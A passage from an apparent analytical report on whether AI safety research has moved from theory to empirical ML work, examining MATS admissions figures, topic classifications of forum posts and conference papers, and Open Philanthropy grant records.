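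Stream counts for winter 2027 show a similar pattern. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 34 streams under Empirical and six under Theory. Four appear under both, which leaves 30 under Empirical but not Theory and two under Theory but not Empirical. But the Empirical track includes a lot of work other than ML engineering. Seven of its streams also belong to the biosecurity track. MATS describes another as building simplified mathematical models of how deep learning works, and asks for a background in statistical physics or nonlinear dynamical systems.

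Some mentors still want nearly the same kind of people that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute wanted in 2014. For summer 2026, MATS advertised an agent-foundations stream in which an applicant's fit was "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". An excellent philosopher with almost no mathematics might be a fit but would struggle to write or check proofs, while an excellent mathematician might not see which theorems were worth proving without some philosophy. The Alignment Research Center also asked applicants to its stream for a strong mathematical background.

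A member of MATS staff wrote in late 2025 that the programme had increasingly moved from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas. The share of Connectors, the people who build new conceptual approaches, seemed to have fallen, but their number had generally risen as cohorts grew. This is the staff member's impression, with no figures behind it, but it would match the pattern in the invented field of 600 people in the first section.

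The same staff member said that more and more mentors mainly wanted people who could carry out research, generally in ML, and thought this was good. Critics of the programme disagreed. One mentor had found few projects at a recent poster session that tried to understand intelligence in depth. An applicant without coding skills had great difficulty finding a stream for someone who wanted mostly to think and write.

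Fellowships are likely to have a larger share of empirical work than the field their fellows enter, and the format may be part of the reason. A fellow has 10 to 12 weeks to produce something to show funders and employers. An experiment on an existing model can produce a result in that time, while work on a new theory of agency may produce nothing for years.

People can enter the field through programmes other than MATS. SPAR, a remote, part-time research programme, accepted about 300 people in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS. MATS staff gave that figure without a breakdown by area, so it shows how many newcomers the MATS records leave out but not what they work on. The other programmes also attract different people. MATS advises applicants who need to improve their programming to try ARENA or ML4Good, which are technical boot camps, and those who need research experience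 to try SPAR or PIBBSS. A theorist who chose PIBBSS over MATS would lower theory's share of MATS applicants without leaving the field.

### The summer 2026 admissions funnel

The most detailed admissions figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned website titled *MATS fellow selection* and generated on 10 May. It contains 31 short analyses of application records from five cohorts. Its notes about saving things to "project memory" suggest that an AI agent did much of the work. Several of the commentaries contradict their own tables, so the tables are more trustworthy than the text.

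The website's main figures are consistent with MATS's official pages. It shows 126 offers for summer 2026, and MATS expected 120 fellows. Its 5.7% offer rate is within the 4–7% range MATS gives prospective applicants. The official pages also confirm that people could apply to several tracks at once.

MATS first reviewed applications centrally in summer 2026. In earlier cohorts, each stream had mostly reviewed its own applicants. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 1,991 passed an initial screening by a language model. MATS then used a language model to score their materials, and 804 people reached the final stage, in which they applied to individual streams. Of these, 189 were ranked by at least one stream as people it would consider taking. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

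| Track chosen | Applied | Reached final stage | Ranked by a stream | Offers | Offers as a share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |
| Everyone | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7% |

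The offers in the five tracks add up to 186, not 126, because the table counts someone who chose both Empirical and Theory in both rows. Applicants chose about 1.6 tracks on average.

The overlap between tracks matters most for theory. Of the 126 people with offers, 36 (29%) had chosen the Theory track and 107 had chosen Empirical, leaving 19 who had not chosen Empirical. At least 17 of the 36 had therefore chosen both tracks. Empirical streams may have taken those people, so the share of the cohort doing theory could be below 29%. MATS would need to publish offers by stream to show how many people do theory.

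In the website's table, compute applicants did worse than empirical applicants at every stage, and theory applicants did better at only one, when streams decided whom to rank. Streams ranked 33% of the theory applicants who reached the final stage, compared with 23% of the empirical applicants, but 48% of the ranked theory applicants got offers, compared with 73% of the empirical ones. These results contradict the website's commentary, according to which theory and compute applicants did better than empirical applicants at most stages.

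One plausible explanation is a shortage of theory places. A mentor with two places can rank six good applicants, and four will go on the waiting list or to another stream. If so, the number of mentors' places limited the theory track, rather than a lack of suitable people. This is uncertain because some of those 75 ranked applicants were probably also on empirical streams' lists.

### How MATS scored empirical applicants

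MATS used a formula to decide which empirical applicants would reach the final stage:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills,

where

technical execution = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics.

Mathematics therefore has a direct weight of 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07, or 7% of the score. ML engineering has 17.5%, two and a half times as much, and software engineering has 10.5%.

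The formula's multiplier for research relevance could affect a mathematician's total score more than the 7% weight on mathematics. MATS multiplied the research-skills score by 1 if the applicant's research was directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. If every attribute is scored from 0 to 1, a topologist with perfect research skills but a distant topic loses 0.20 from the total score, and a perfect mathematics score adds back only 0.07. But a good mathematician may have earned a high research-skills score partly through mathematics, so the 7% understates its total influence.

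MATS staff chose these weights by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* compares them with the weights that would best predict which applicants the mentors later ranked.

| Attribute | Weight in the formula | Weight fitted to mentors' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| ML engineering | 0.175 | 0 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.148 |
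| Mathematics | 0.070 | 0.234 |
| Soft skills | 0.150 | 0.047 |

On these figures, mathematics predicted the mentors' choices much better than its weight in the formula implied. ML engineering didn't help predict them; its fitted weight was slightly negative, and the analyst set it to zero. This is almost the opposite of what the usual account would lead us to expect, though the evidence for it is weaker than it appears.

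The fitted weights barely improve the predictions. The website measures accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unranked one, where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The original formula scored 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.74), and the fitted weights scored 0.71 (0.64 to 0.78). The analyst appears to have tested the fitted weights on the same applicants used to find them, which would make the weights look better than they are.

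The comparison includes only people who reached the final stage. The formula had already removed many of the weaker ML engineers, so mentors may have cared a great deal about ML engineering but found that nearly everyone remaining was good enough at it.

Missing scores are an even bigger problem. The analyst dropped anyone without all five scores, which left 480 applicants, including 65 whom a stream had ranked. The funnel shows 638 empirical applicants at the final stage, 147 of them ranked. If both analyses define the group in the same way, the 158 people dropped included 82 of the ranked applicants, so the fitted weights describe fewer than half of those who succeeded. The rest could have had quite different strengths.

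Coding skill also helped applicants get into MATS without clearly predicting how well they would do there. In winter 2023–24, MATS introduced a coding test for some empirical applicants, to measure general programming ability rather than ML experience. Of the fellows accepted that winter, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Across three later cohorts, MATS found that test scores predicted admission fairly well but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme. Only people who got in were rated, and most of them had presumably done well on the test, so the narrow range of scores would make a correlation hard to detect. Even so, the website recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

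### What different mentors rewarded

A single set of weights also hides differences between streams. MATS analysed groups of streams to measure how strongly each attribute was associated with being ranked by interpretability, evaluations or control mentors. The figures below are coefficients from a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each attribute with the others held constant. A positive coefficient means applicants with more of the attribute were more likely to be ranked.

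| Group of streams | Research skills | ML engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so the +1.16 for mathematics means an applicant one standard deviation stronger in mathematics had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream. For control streams, the same difference in mathematics multiplied the odds by only about 1.2, while one standard deviation in software engineering multiplied them by 1.6. The website's commentary says control streams weighted mathematics "strongly negative", but the coefficient in its table is small and positive.

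The website gives no confidence intervals for these coefficients, but their minimum width can be estimated roughly. The standard error is at least about 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of applicants in the regression and *p* is the share of them ranked. Interpretability had 325 applicants, of whom at most 41 were ranked, so its standard error is at least about 0.17. The 95% interval for +1.16 is then roughly 0.8 to 1.5 at best, and missing scores probably make it wider. The margins for the other two groups are at least ±0.3.

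By that standard, interpretability mentors almost certainly favoured mathematics, and favoured it more than control mentors did. Control streams probably favoured software engineering, but this is less certain. The differences in ML engineering are too small to be meaningful. In the evaluations group, the five attributes together predicted mentors' choices no better than the general formula had, so none of that group's coefficients is strong evidence.

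It is also unclear what the "mathematics" score measures. It is a language model's rating of the application materials, not an exam result. If the model gave high marks for prizes and degrees from famous universities, interpretability mentors may have been responding to general ability rather than mathematical skill. Individual mentors' preferences are even harder to establish. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports correlations from −0.60 to +0.88 between streams' rankings and the central score, but many streams ranked only five to ten people.

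If mentors had similar preferences in 2024, the shift in MATS's portfolio would have changed which skills helped applicants get in. Moving places from interpretability to control would favour software engineers over people with strong mathematics, although both areas are empirical. This would be a small shift of the kind the usual account describes, but it would have happened well after the field supposedly gave up on theory.

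MATS's advice to applicants doesn't reflect the importance of mathematics in interpretability. Under technical skills, MATS tells them to improve their ML and software engineering, join a boot camp and practise coding challenges. The page doesn't say that some mentors appear to value mathematics more than any of these. The announcement for autumn 2026 is a little more encouraging, since MATS welcomes technical researchers who reason well but have no ML experience.

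### Applicants' education

MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives applicants' highest level of education for five cohorts.

| Cohort | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| Summer 2025 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| Winter 2026 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
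| Summer 2026 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

In the table, the bachelor's share falls from 44% to 35%, while the doctoral share rises from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then falls to 8%. According to the commentary, however, the bachelor's share has grown, the doctoral share has "shrunk modestly", and applicants are becoming less formally qualified.

The totals, which the original table doesn't include, suggest why. The shares in each of the first four cohorts add up to about 100%, allowing for rounding and a few blanks, but those in the last add up to only 75% because about 550 of its 2,210 applications have no recorded level. A new application form may have worded the doctoral options differently, so that the analyst's code didn't recognise them. The true doctoral share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the applicants with no recorded level had doctorates, to 33%, if all of them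 did, which would continue the earlier rise. The table therefore can't show whether the doctoral share rose or fell in summer 2026.

The cohorts also overlap. About 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so a trend across cohorts partly reflects the same people getting older and finishing their degrees.

The table gives the level of each degree but not its subject, so even complete figures on education would be little help in detecting a shift from mathematics to engineering. Doctorates in topology and ML would both count as doctoral. MATS has the CVs of applicants to several recent cohorts, so it could count their degree subjects and compare applicants with those admitted to each kind of stream.

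## Topics of Alignment Forum posts and research papers

Published posts and papers cover more people and more years than MATS's records, which cover only a few cohorts of people near the start of their careers. McAleese estimated past activity from present numbers, but posts and papers are dated, so researchers can count them by year. To find trends in topics, researchers first have to sort thousands of texts into a handful of categories, and those trends may not match changes in the number of people working on each topic.

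Researchers can identify topics by counting the tags that readers attach to texts, or by having a program group texts with similar wording without giving it a list of topics. Several recent studies instead give a language model a list of topic definitions and ask it to choose one for each paper.

### Counting tags

The Alignment Forum shares posts and tags with LessWrong, a larger discussion site. *Quick guide to tagging* explains that users can tag a post, vote on how relevant a tag is, or propose a new one. Because a post can have several tags, the shares of posts with each tag can add up to more than 100%, as they do on the 80,000 Hours job board.

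Tagging began around 2020, and volunteers then worked through the older posts, finishing in August of that year. They aimed to cover only posts with more than 25 karma, the score from readers' votes. *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* points out that old posts needed more upvotes to reach this cutoff, because an ordinary upvote had once added one point but by 2020 added two for most long-standing users. The volunteers were therefore more likely to skip an old post than an equally popular new one, so a count by tag could make the topics of the early years look smaller than they were.

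Tags also mix research with other writing. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page lists the long essay "Embedded Agency" alongside a video series for beginners and the announcement of a new organisation. The page dates each post but gives no yearly totals, and nobody seems to have published such totals for the Alignment Forum. On LessWrong as a whole, posts with the broad AI tag rose steeply from April 2022 while most other subjects held steady. This rise shows that the site turned towards AI, but it doesn't measure the mix of theory and experiment within AI safety.

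### Sorting texts by their wording

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) grouped texts by wording in *Understanding AI alignment research*, and their results are the main baseline for the years before 2022. Their full dataset includes blogs, books and interview transcripts, but they analyzed its two largest sources of research, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. They found most of the papers through existing bibliographies and a newsletter.

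They then used a model called SPECTER to turn each text into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects should get vectors that lie close together. SPECTER was trained on scientific papers and the citations between them, and it takes only a title and an abstract as input. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

The next step was k-means, a standard method for sorting vectors into clusters. The user picks the number of clusters, *k*. The program places *k* centres among the vectors, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

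total = Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is the vector for text *i* and *m*ᵢ is the centre of its cluster. The team set *k* to five. They also used a method called UMAP to reduce the 768 dimensions to two, but only to draw a map. The clusters come from the full vectors.

K-means produces unnamed clusters, so Kirchner and colleagues chose a name for each by looking at its most prolific authors, and then checked the name against the cluster's most common words.

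| Cluster | Subject | Texts | Share of texts | Share by the five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Conceptual and formal groundwork | 988 | 31% | 45% |
| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | 21% | 25% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% | 13% |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | 18% | 29% |
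| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | 12% | 18% |

(The last column adds up the five authors' separate counts, so it counts a text by two of them twice. The clusters contain 3,201 texts, 356 more than the two sources supplied, perhaps because the figures come from different versions of the dataset.)

The team shows how the clusters' shares changed over time only in a graph, without percentages. They conclude from it that the field began with alignment foundations and that other subfields then emerged in parallel. This fits the usual account, but the graph doesn't give a figure for how far theory's share had fallen by 2022.

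The reported number of articles grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 a year in 2022. The Forum posts for the analysis were downloaded on 21 March 2022, so the 2022 figure is presumably a recent yearly rate rather than a count for the full year.

Part of that growth, perhaps most of it, reflects the opening of the Forum in 2018. People had been writing elsewhere before then, but the growth figures leave out, for example, the dataset's 479 articles from MIRI's website. The team thought that leaving out blogs caused little bias, because writers tend to repost or announce their work on the Forum. That is a good argument for 2021 but a weak one for 2014, when the Forum didn't exist.

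### What five clusters and a 75% cutoff do

The k-means total tends to fall as *k* rises and reaches zero when every text has its own cluster, so researchers can't choose the number of clusters by minimizing it. Kirchner and colleagues plotted the total against *k* and chose a point after which adding clusters reduced it much less. They accept that this choice is partly subjective.

Five clusters are too few to show some relevant changes. The tool alignment cluster covers language models, image classifiers and robustness, judging by its most common words. A researcher who moved from interpreting a language model to testing it for dangerous abilities would probably have stayed in that cluster. With ten clusters, alignment foundations might have split into several smaller topics, each with a much lower share, even though nobody had changed their work.

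Using two clusters might have separated theory from experiments, the comparison relevant to the usual account, or it might just as easily have separated Forum posts from papers, since the two tend to occupy different regions of the team's map. The team also warns that texts in the same cluster may use different methods. A proof about reward functions and an experiment that teaches a robot from demonstrations share a lot of vocabulary, so the size of the "agent alignment" cluster doesn't measure how many people train agents.

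The number of arXiv papers seemed to drop after 2019, and the team suspected that they had missed recent ones because their main bibliography dated from 2020. They later trained a classifier to distinguish their 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers cited in them. They used it to score every paper in arXiv's AI section and kept those above the 75% cutoff. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had started with.

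With a lower cutoff they would have kept more papers about other things, and with a higher one they would have lost more real alignment papers. They chose 75% after looking at the scores of Forum posts and reading some of the texts. (The classifier's accuracy score also happens to be 0.75. That means that a randomly chosen alignment paper would outscore a randomly chosen cited paper three times out of four.)

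A classifier like this can also show growth in alignment research when there was none. Suppose arXiv's AI section receives 10,000 papers in a year, 200 of them about alignment, and the classifier accepts 70% of the alignment papers and 5% of the rest (both rates are invented). It would count 630 papers, of which 140 are about alignment. If the section then doubles in size while the number of alignment papers stays at 200, the count rises to 1,130. The team checked that the classifier reliably rejected 1,000 quantum physics papers, but ordinary AI papers are much harder to distinguish from alignment papers.

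The cutoff doesn't affect the cluster shares in the table, because the team never assigned the added papers to clusters. But the 4,621 added papers outnumber the texts in all five clusters combined. The team found that applied work (agent and tool alignment) mostly appeared on arXiv, while foundations, value alignment and governance mostly appeared on the Forum. If all the added papers were applied work, the share of alignment foundations would fall from 31% to 13%. The true effect is probably smaller, but 31% is likely too high for the literature as a whole.

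### Outputs by agenda in 2025

The 2025 *Shallow review* lists papers and posts under each agenda, mostly from December 2024 to November 2025. Arb Research lists 34 outputs for capability evaluations, 13 for tests of autonomy and 7 for tests of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. It lists 44 for sparse coding, an interpretability method, and 10 for agent foundations. The table adds up the lists within three broad areas.

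| Area | Agendas | Outputs listed | Longest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | Sparse coding (44) |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | Red-teaming (57) |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | Three agendas with 10 each, including agent foundations |

(An output that appears under two agendas counts twice.)

These lists are incomplete. The reviewers collected more than 2,000 links and kept about 700 to give readers a picture of each agenda, and they admit that they mostly capture work that is easy to write up. A keyword search of arXiv in *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 657 papers from 2025 on mechanistic interpretability and two related techniques, more than three times the 202 outputs the review lists for interpretability more broadly.

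The lists are probably less complete for popular agendas than for small ones. A reviewer spent about two hours on each entry, which is enough time to find most of a year's work in agent foundations but not to read hundreds of papers on sparse coding. The ratio of 44 to 10 may therefore understate how much more people wrote about sparse coding.

### Safety papers at conferences

Unlike the study by Kirchner and colleagues, *Whose Safety?* gives shares for separate years. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on titles and abstracts. A first pass sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general ML, and put doubtful cases under safety or ethics. A second pass, with longer instructions, removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue and assigned a main topic to each remaining paper. This left 2,182 safety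 papers.

The counts by topic below are worked out from the published percentages.

| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (55.9%) | about 417 (32.5%) |
| Attacking, constraining and testing models | 6 (18%) | about 769 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | about 8 (0.6%) |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |

Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell almost to zero, even though the number of papers on it rose from six to about eight. The share fell because other topics grew much more, as in the invented field of 600 people. The 2020 share of 17.6% is very rough because there were only 34 safety papers that year, so each accounts for about three percentage points. Even so, many papers would have to be misclassified for the share to have actually risen.

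The growth in research on attacking and constraining models is partly due to definitions. *Whose Safety?* counts attacks on language models as safety research, but attacks on narrow image classifiers as reliability research. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would therefore have entered the safety count without changing fields. When a second language model classified a sample of the papers, it agreed with the first on the broad topic for 85% of them. That is good enough for groups of several hundred papers, but not for a group of six.

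A similar project, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers three of the same conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026. It found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794. The yearly number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%, although the 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS. Of the safety papers, 27 (1.2%) are on agent foundations.

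The two projects agree that theory is a tiny part of conference research, but they disagree about which topics were popular in the early years and whether interpretability has since risen or declined. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability already made up more than half of safety papers in 2020 and has lost share since. Both projects used DeepSeek models on titles and abstracts, and the disagreement most likely comes from different definitions and the small number of early papers.

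How a study defines safety can affect its results even more than its choice of topics. *Whose Safety?* compares its labels with those in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2026), which counts robustness and uncertainty as safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, *Whose Safety?* gave only 27% the same label and put most of the others under reliability or general ML. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives an older estimate that safety makes up 2% of all AI research, but its definition of safety includes work on bias, and its total covers research well beyond these conferences.

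*A genealogy of AI safety* counts arXiv papers that match a set of safety phrases, which avoids having to classify each paper. The count rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, roughly elevenfold. Papers on interpretability rose from 69 to 657, about ninefold, so they kept pace fairly well with the field. The method works badly for theory because researchers have changed their terms. The search finds almost nothing on agent foundations before 2024, although MIRI had been doing such work for a decade.

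*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, also found that the number of publications had grown since 2016. It ranks terms by how frequent and distinctive they are, but its word cloud combines all years, so it can't show whether topics changed.

These sources give very different figures for theory.

| Source | Texts | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Forum posts and arXiv papers up to early 2022 | Alignment foundations | 31% |
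| Arb Research | Selected papers and posts, mostly 2025 | Nine theory agendas | 8–9% |
| *Whose Safety?* | Papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Agent foundations | 1.7% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Agent foundations | 1.2% |

Much of the difference between the table's 31% and about 1% comes from where people publish, and the periods overlap, so the two figures do not establish a decline. By early 2022, three authors (Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski) had up to 343 texts between them in the foundations cluster. The ten conferences published 37 papers on agent foundations in six years.

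Conference proceedings also omit some new experimental work. *Whose Safety?* found two papers on AI control in six years of proceedings, whereas the 2025 *Shallow review* lists 22 outputs on control from about one year.

None of these categories records whether a paper's authors proved a theorem or trained a model. *Whose Safety?* comes closest, because it also used the language model to label whether each paper used formal theory or a formal proof, but its published table of methods includes neither. Its authors plan to release the data, and the yearly share of safety papers with proofs would be better evidence about mathematical skill than any of the topic counts.

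### From texts to people

This example uses invented numbers but realistic publishing habits. A field has 20 theorists and 20 experimenters. Each theorist writes six Forum posts a year without co-authors. The experimenters work in four teams of five. Three teams publish two conference papers each, and the fourth works inside a company and publishes nothing.

| What is counted | Theorists | Experimenters | Theorists' share |
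|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Texts | 120 | 6 | 95% |
| Names on texts, counting repeats | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| Different authors | 20 | 15 | 57% |
| Conference papers | 0 | 6 | 0% |

In general, a group's yearly number of texts is

texts = *n* × *p* × *q* / *a*,

where *n* is the number of people, *p* the share of them who publish, *q* the number of texts each of those people works on, and *a* the number of authors per text. For the experimenters this is 20 × 0.75 × 2 / 5 = 6. Shares of texts match shares of people only if *p* × *q* / *a* is the same for every group, and a trend in texts matches a trend in people only if the groups' ratios also stay in proportion over time.

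The evidence suggests that counts of texts and counts of authors differ a good deal. Kirchner and colleagues found that Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. Some early posts may have had unlisted co-authors, since the Forum didn't let all users add them until 2019. The five most prolific authors account for up to 45% of the texts in alignment foundations, but only 13% in tool alignment. Armstrong alone has at least 239 texts across four clusters. Without his texts, the foundations share would fall from 31% to 28%. A count of different authors would almost certainly show a smaller share for theory than the count of texts does.

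Publishing habits have also changed. The Forum's opening gave theorists an easy place to post short pieces, which would have raised how many texts each of them published. AI companies publish some experimental work on their own websites, as Anthropic did with its Transformer Circuits papers, so a count of Forum posts or conference papers can miss it. Some work never becomes public. The 2025 *Shallow review* has a section for organisations that are active but had no public output that year.

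Conference papers have the opposite problem, because many of their authors are outside the workforce that McAleese counted. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but only 150 of 954 (16%) did in 2026. By its own estimate, the project missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to explain the drop. Safety organisations are publishing far more, but most of the growth comes from other researchers, many of whom may write one safety paper and then return to other topics.

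An organisation's paper count also depends heavily on how a study assigns credit. In the same project, Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers, but its staff co-wrote 107. A count by lead organisation would therefore miss most of the papers its researchers worked on.

AI tools now affect the number of texts per person as well. *Whose Safety?* used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, revise parts of the text and help check the code, and other models to classify the papers. Reading all 69,290 abstracts at two minutes each would have taken one person about 2,300 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. If other researchers save similar amounts of time, the number of papers will grow faster than the number of people writing them.

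The number of safety papers is growing faster than estimates of the workforce. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 370 safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025, while McAleese estimated that the technical workforce was growing by 21% a year. Safety papers by researchers from outside the field probably explain more of this difference than AI tools do, but nobody has separated the two effects. We also don't know whether AI tools save more time for theorists or for experimenters. If they save more for experimenters, experimenters' share of papers will rise even if the workforce stays the same.

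## Grant categories

Grants record work that a funder has agreed to pay for, unlike papers, which record finished work. Funders date their grants and often publish them, so an analyst can sort them by subject and see how each subject's share changes from year to year. Most of the evidence comes from the field's largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

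### From a grant record to a research area

A grant record usually lists a recipient, an amount, a date and a sentence or two about the purpose, so the analyst has to add the research area.

Some grants are easy to classify by research area. Open Philanthropy gave $517,693 over two years for a benchmark of how well language-model agents handle data science, which clearly belongs under evaluations. But the stated purpose of its $1,557,000 grant to Timaeus was operating expenses, and Timaeus recruits both theorists and experimentalists, so the record alone isn't enough to determine the research area. Its grant of roughly $5.4 million to Oxford for a technical AI governance programme fits about equally well under governance and technical research.

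Bigger grants tend to be harder to classify. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces a September 2025 record of a three-year, $28.7 million grant for a technical research team, a fellowship programme and a governance team. The record doesn't divide the money among them, so any split is a guess.

A funder's own grant categories can also mislead. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a grant of about $1 million to ARENA, a boot camp that teaches ML engineering. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a search of its technical safety grants would miss this spending on ML engineering, the skill named in the usual account.

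Reading every record closely takes a long time, so analysts use shortcuts. Manifund (2026), a funding platform, uses AI for most of the tagging in its grant database, Trace, and warns that the tags "may be inaccurate". *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) is based on a brief look at the websites of 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had chosen to support, and puts 86% of the money under AI. This single category covers the whole field, so it doesn't distinguish theorists from engineers.

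*A genealogy of AI safety* sorts grants by research area and finds only about $1 million for interpretability. That total is too low even for clearly labelled grants, since Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability in November 2023. The largest category is field-building, with $326 million of the $764 million in itemised grants. It includes fellowships, funds that make further grants, and large government programmes, so more than two-fifths of the money has a label that doesn't name a research area.

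### The first grants

Grants can't provide a baseline for 2014, because *A genealogy of AI safety* records almost no money before then. The first big donors arrived in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI that January. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million that year, and it began making research grants.

Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. Most of the increase came from two grants. In 2016, $5.6 million went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies how machines could learn what people value, and in March 2017, $30 million went to OpenAI. Without these grants, spending would have been about $1.2 million in 2015, $1 million in 2016 and $13.2 million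 in 2017.

Neither grant went to agent foundations. If an analyst counts the OpenAI grant as ML research, that category makes up at least 69% of the 2017 total, and the move to engineering appears to have happened by then. But the grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on making models more capable as well as on safety. The early record shows that the first large funder backed ML organisations almost from the start, but it is much weaker evidence of which skills the funder thought safety research needed.

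### Evaluations in the 2024 list

In October 2024, an analyst spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's recent grants by research area, mostly from their names. Excluding policy grants, the analyst found $28 million for technical safety in 2024. About $19 million of that (68%) was for evaluations and benchmarks, while every other technical category had shrunk.

| Year | Technical safety grants other than evaluations |
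|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 | $10.8 million (projected) |

The projection matches the $9 million recorded in the first ten months, scaled to a full year. On these figures, funding outside evaluations fell by 83% in two years.

A grant-maker at Open Philanthropy agreed with most of the analysis but said the 2024 list was incomplete, because two months of the year remained and the funder had not yet published some grants it had approved. They also said many of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for much of its technical training and field-building through its capacity-building programme, which the analyst had not included.

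These objections affect the share of funding going to evaluations much more than they affect the fall in other funding. The second row below uses an invented figure for the missing grants. The third uses Coefficient Giving's total of $168 million for its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

| What the 2024 total includes | Total | Evaluations' share |
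|---|---|---|
| Technical grants published by October | $28 million | 68% |
| The same, plus $10 million of unpublished grants for other technical work | $38 million | 50% |
| All technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | 11% |

Open Philanthropy probably published more evaluation grants after October, which would make the last figure too low. Even so, a reader who saw only the 68% would badly overestimate the share of the funder's safety money that went to evaluations.

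Unpublished grants are less likely to explain the fall in other technical funding. To bring 2024 up to the level of 2023, Open Philanthropy would have needed about $34 million of unpublished grants outside evaluations. That is more than the total of all the grants on the list, and the grant-maker described the underestimate as modest. The size of the fall is still uncertain because other counts differ. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023, far below the analyst's $43.4 million. Changes in funding for a single recipient can also have a large effect on the totals. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. If the analyst counted both amounts, Redwood accounts for more than a quarter of the drop in 2023.

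A fall in funding doesn't necessarily mean the funder lost interest. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grant-makers had held back its technical funding for a year or two. Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring people with the right technical knowledge. Favaloro added that the team looked for good projects it was missing and found surprisingly few that were ready to fund. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grant-maker on Coefficient Giving's AI teams would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. That is more than the total for the whole technical list of October 2024, so the funder's hiring can change the mix of research it supports.

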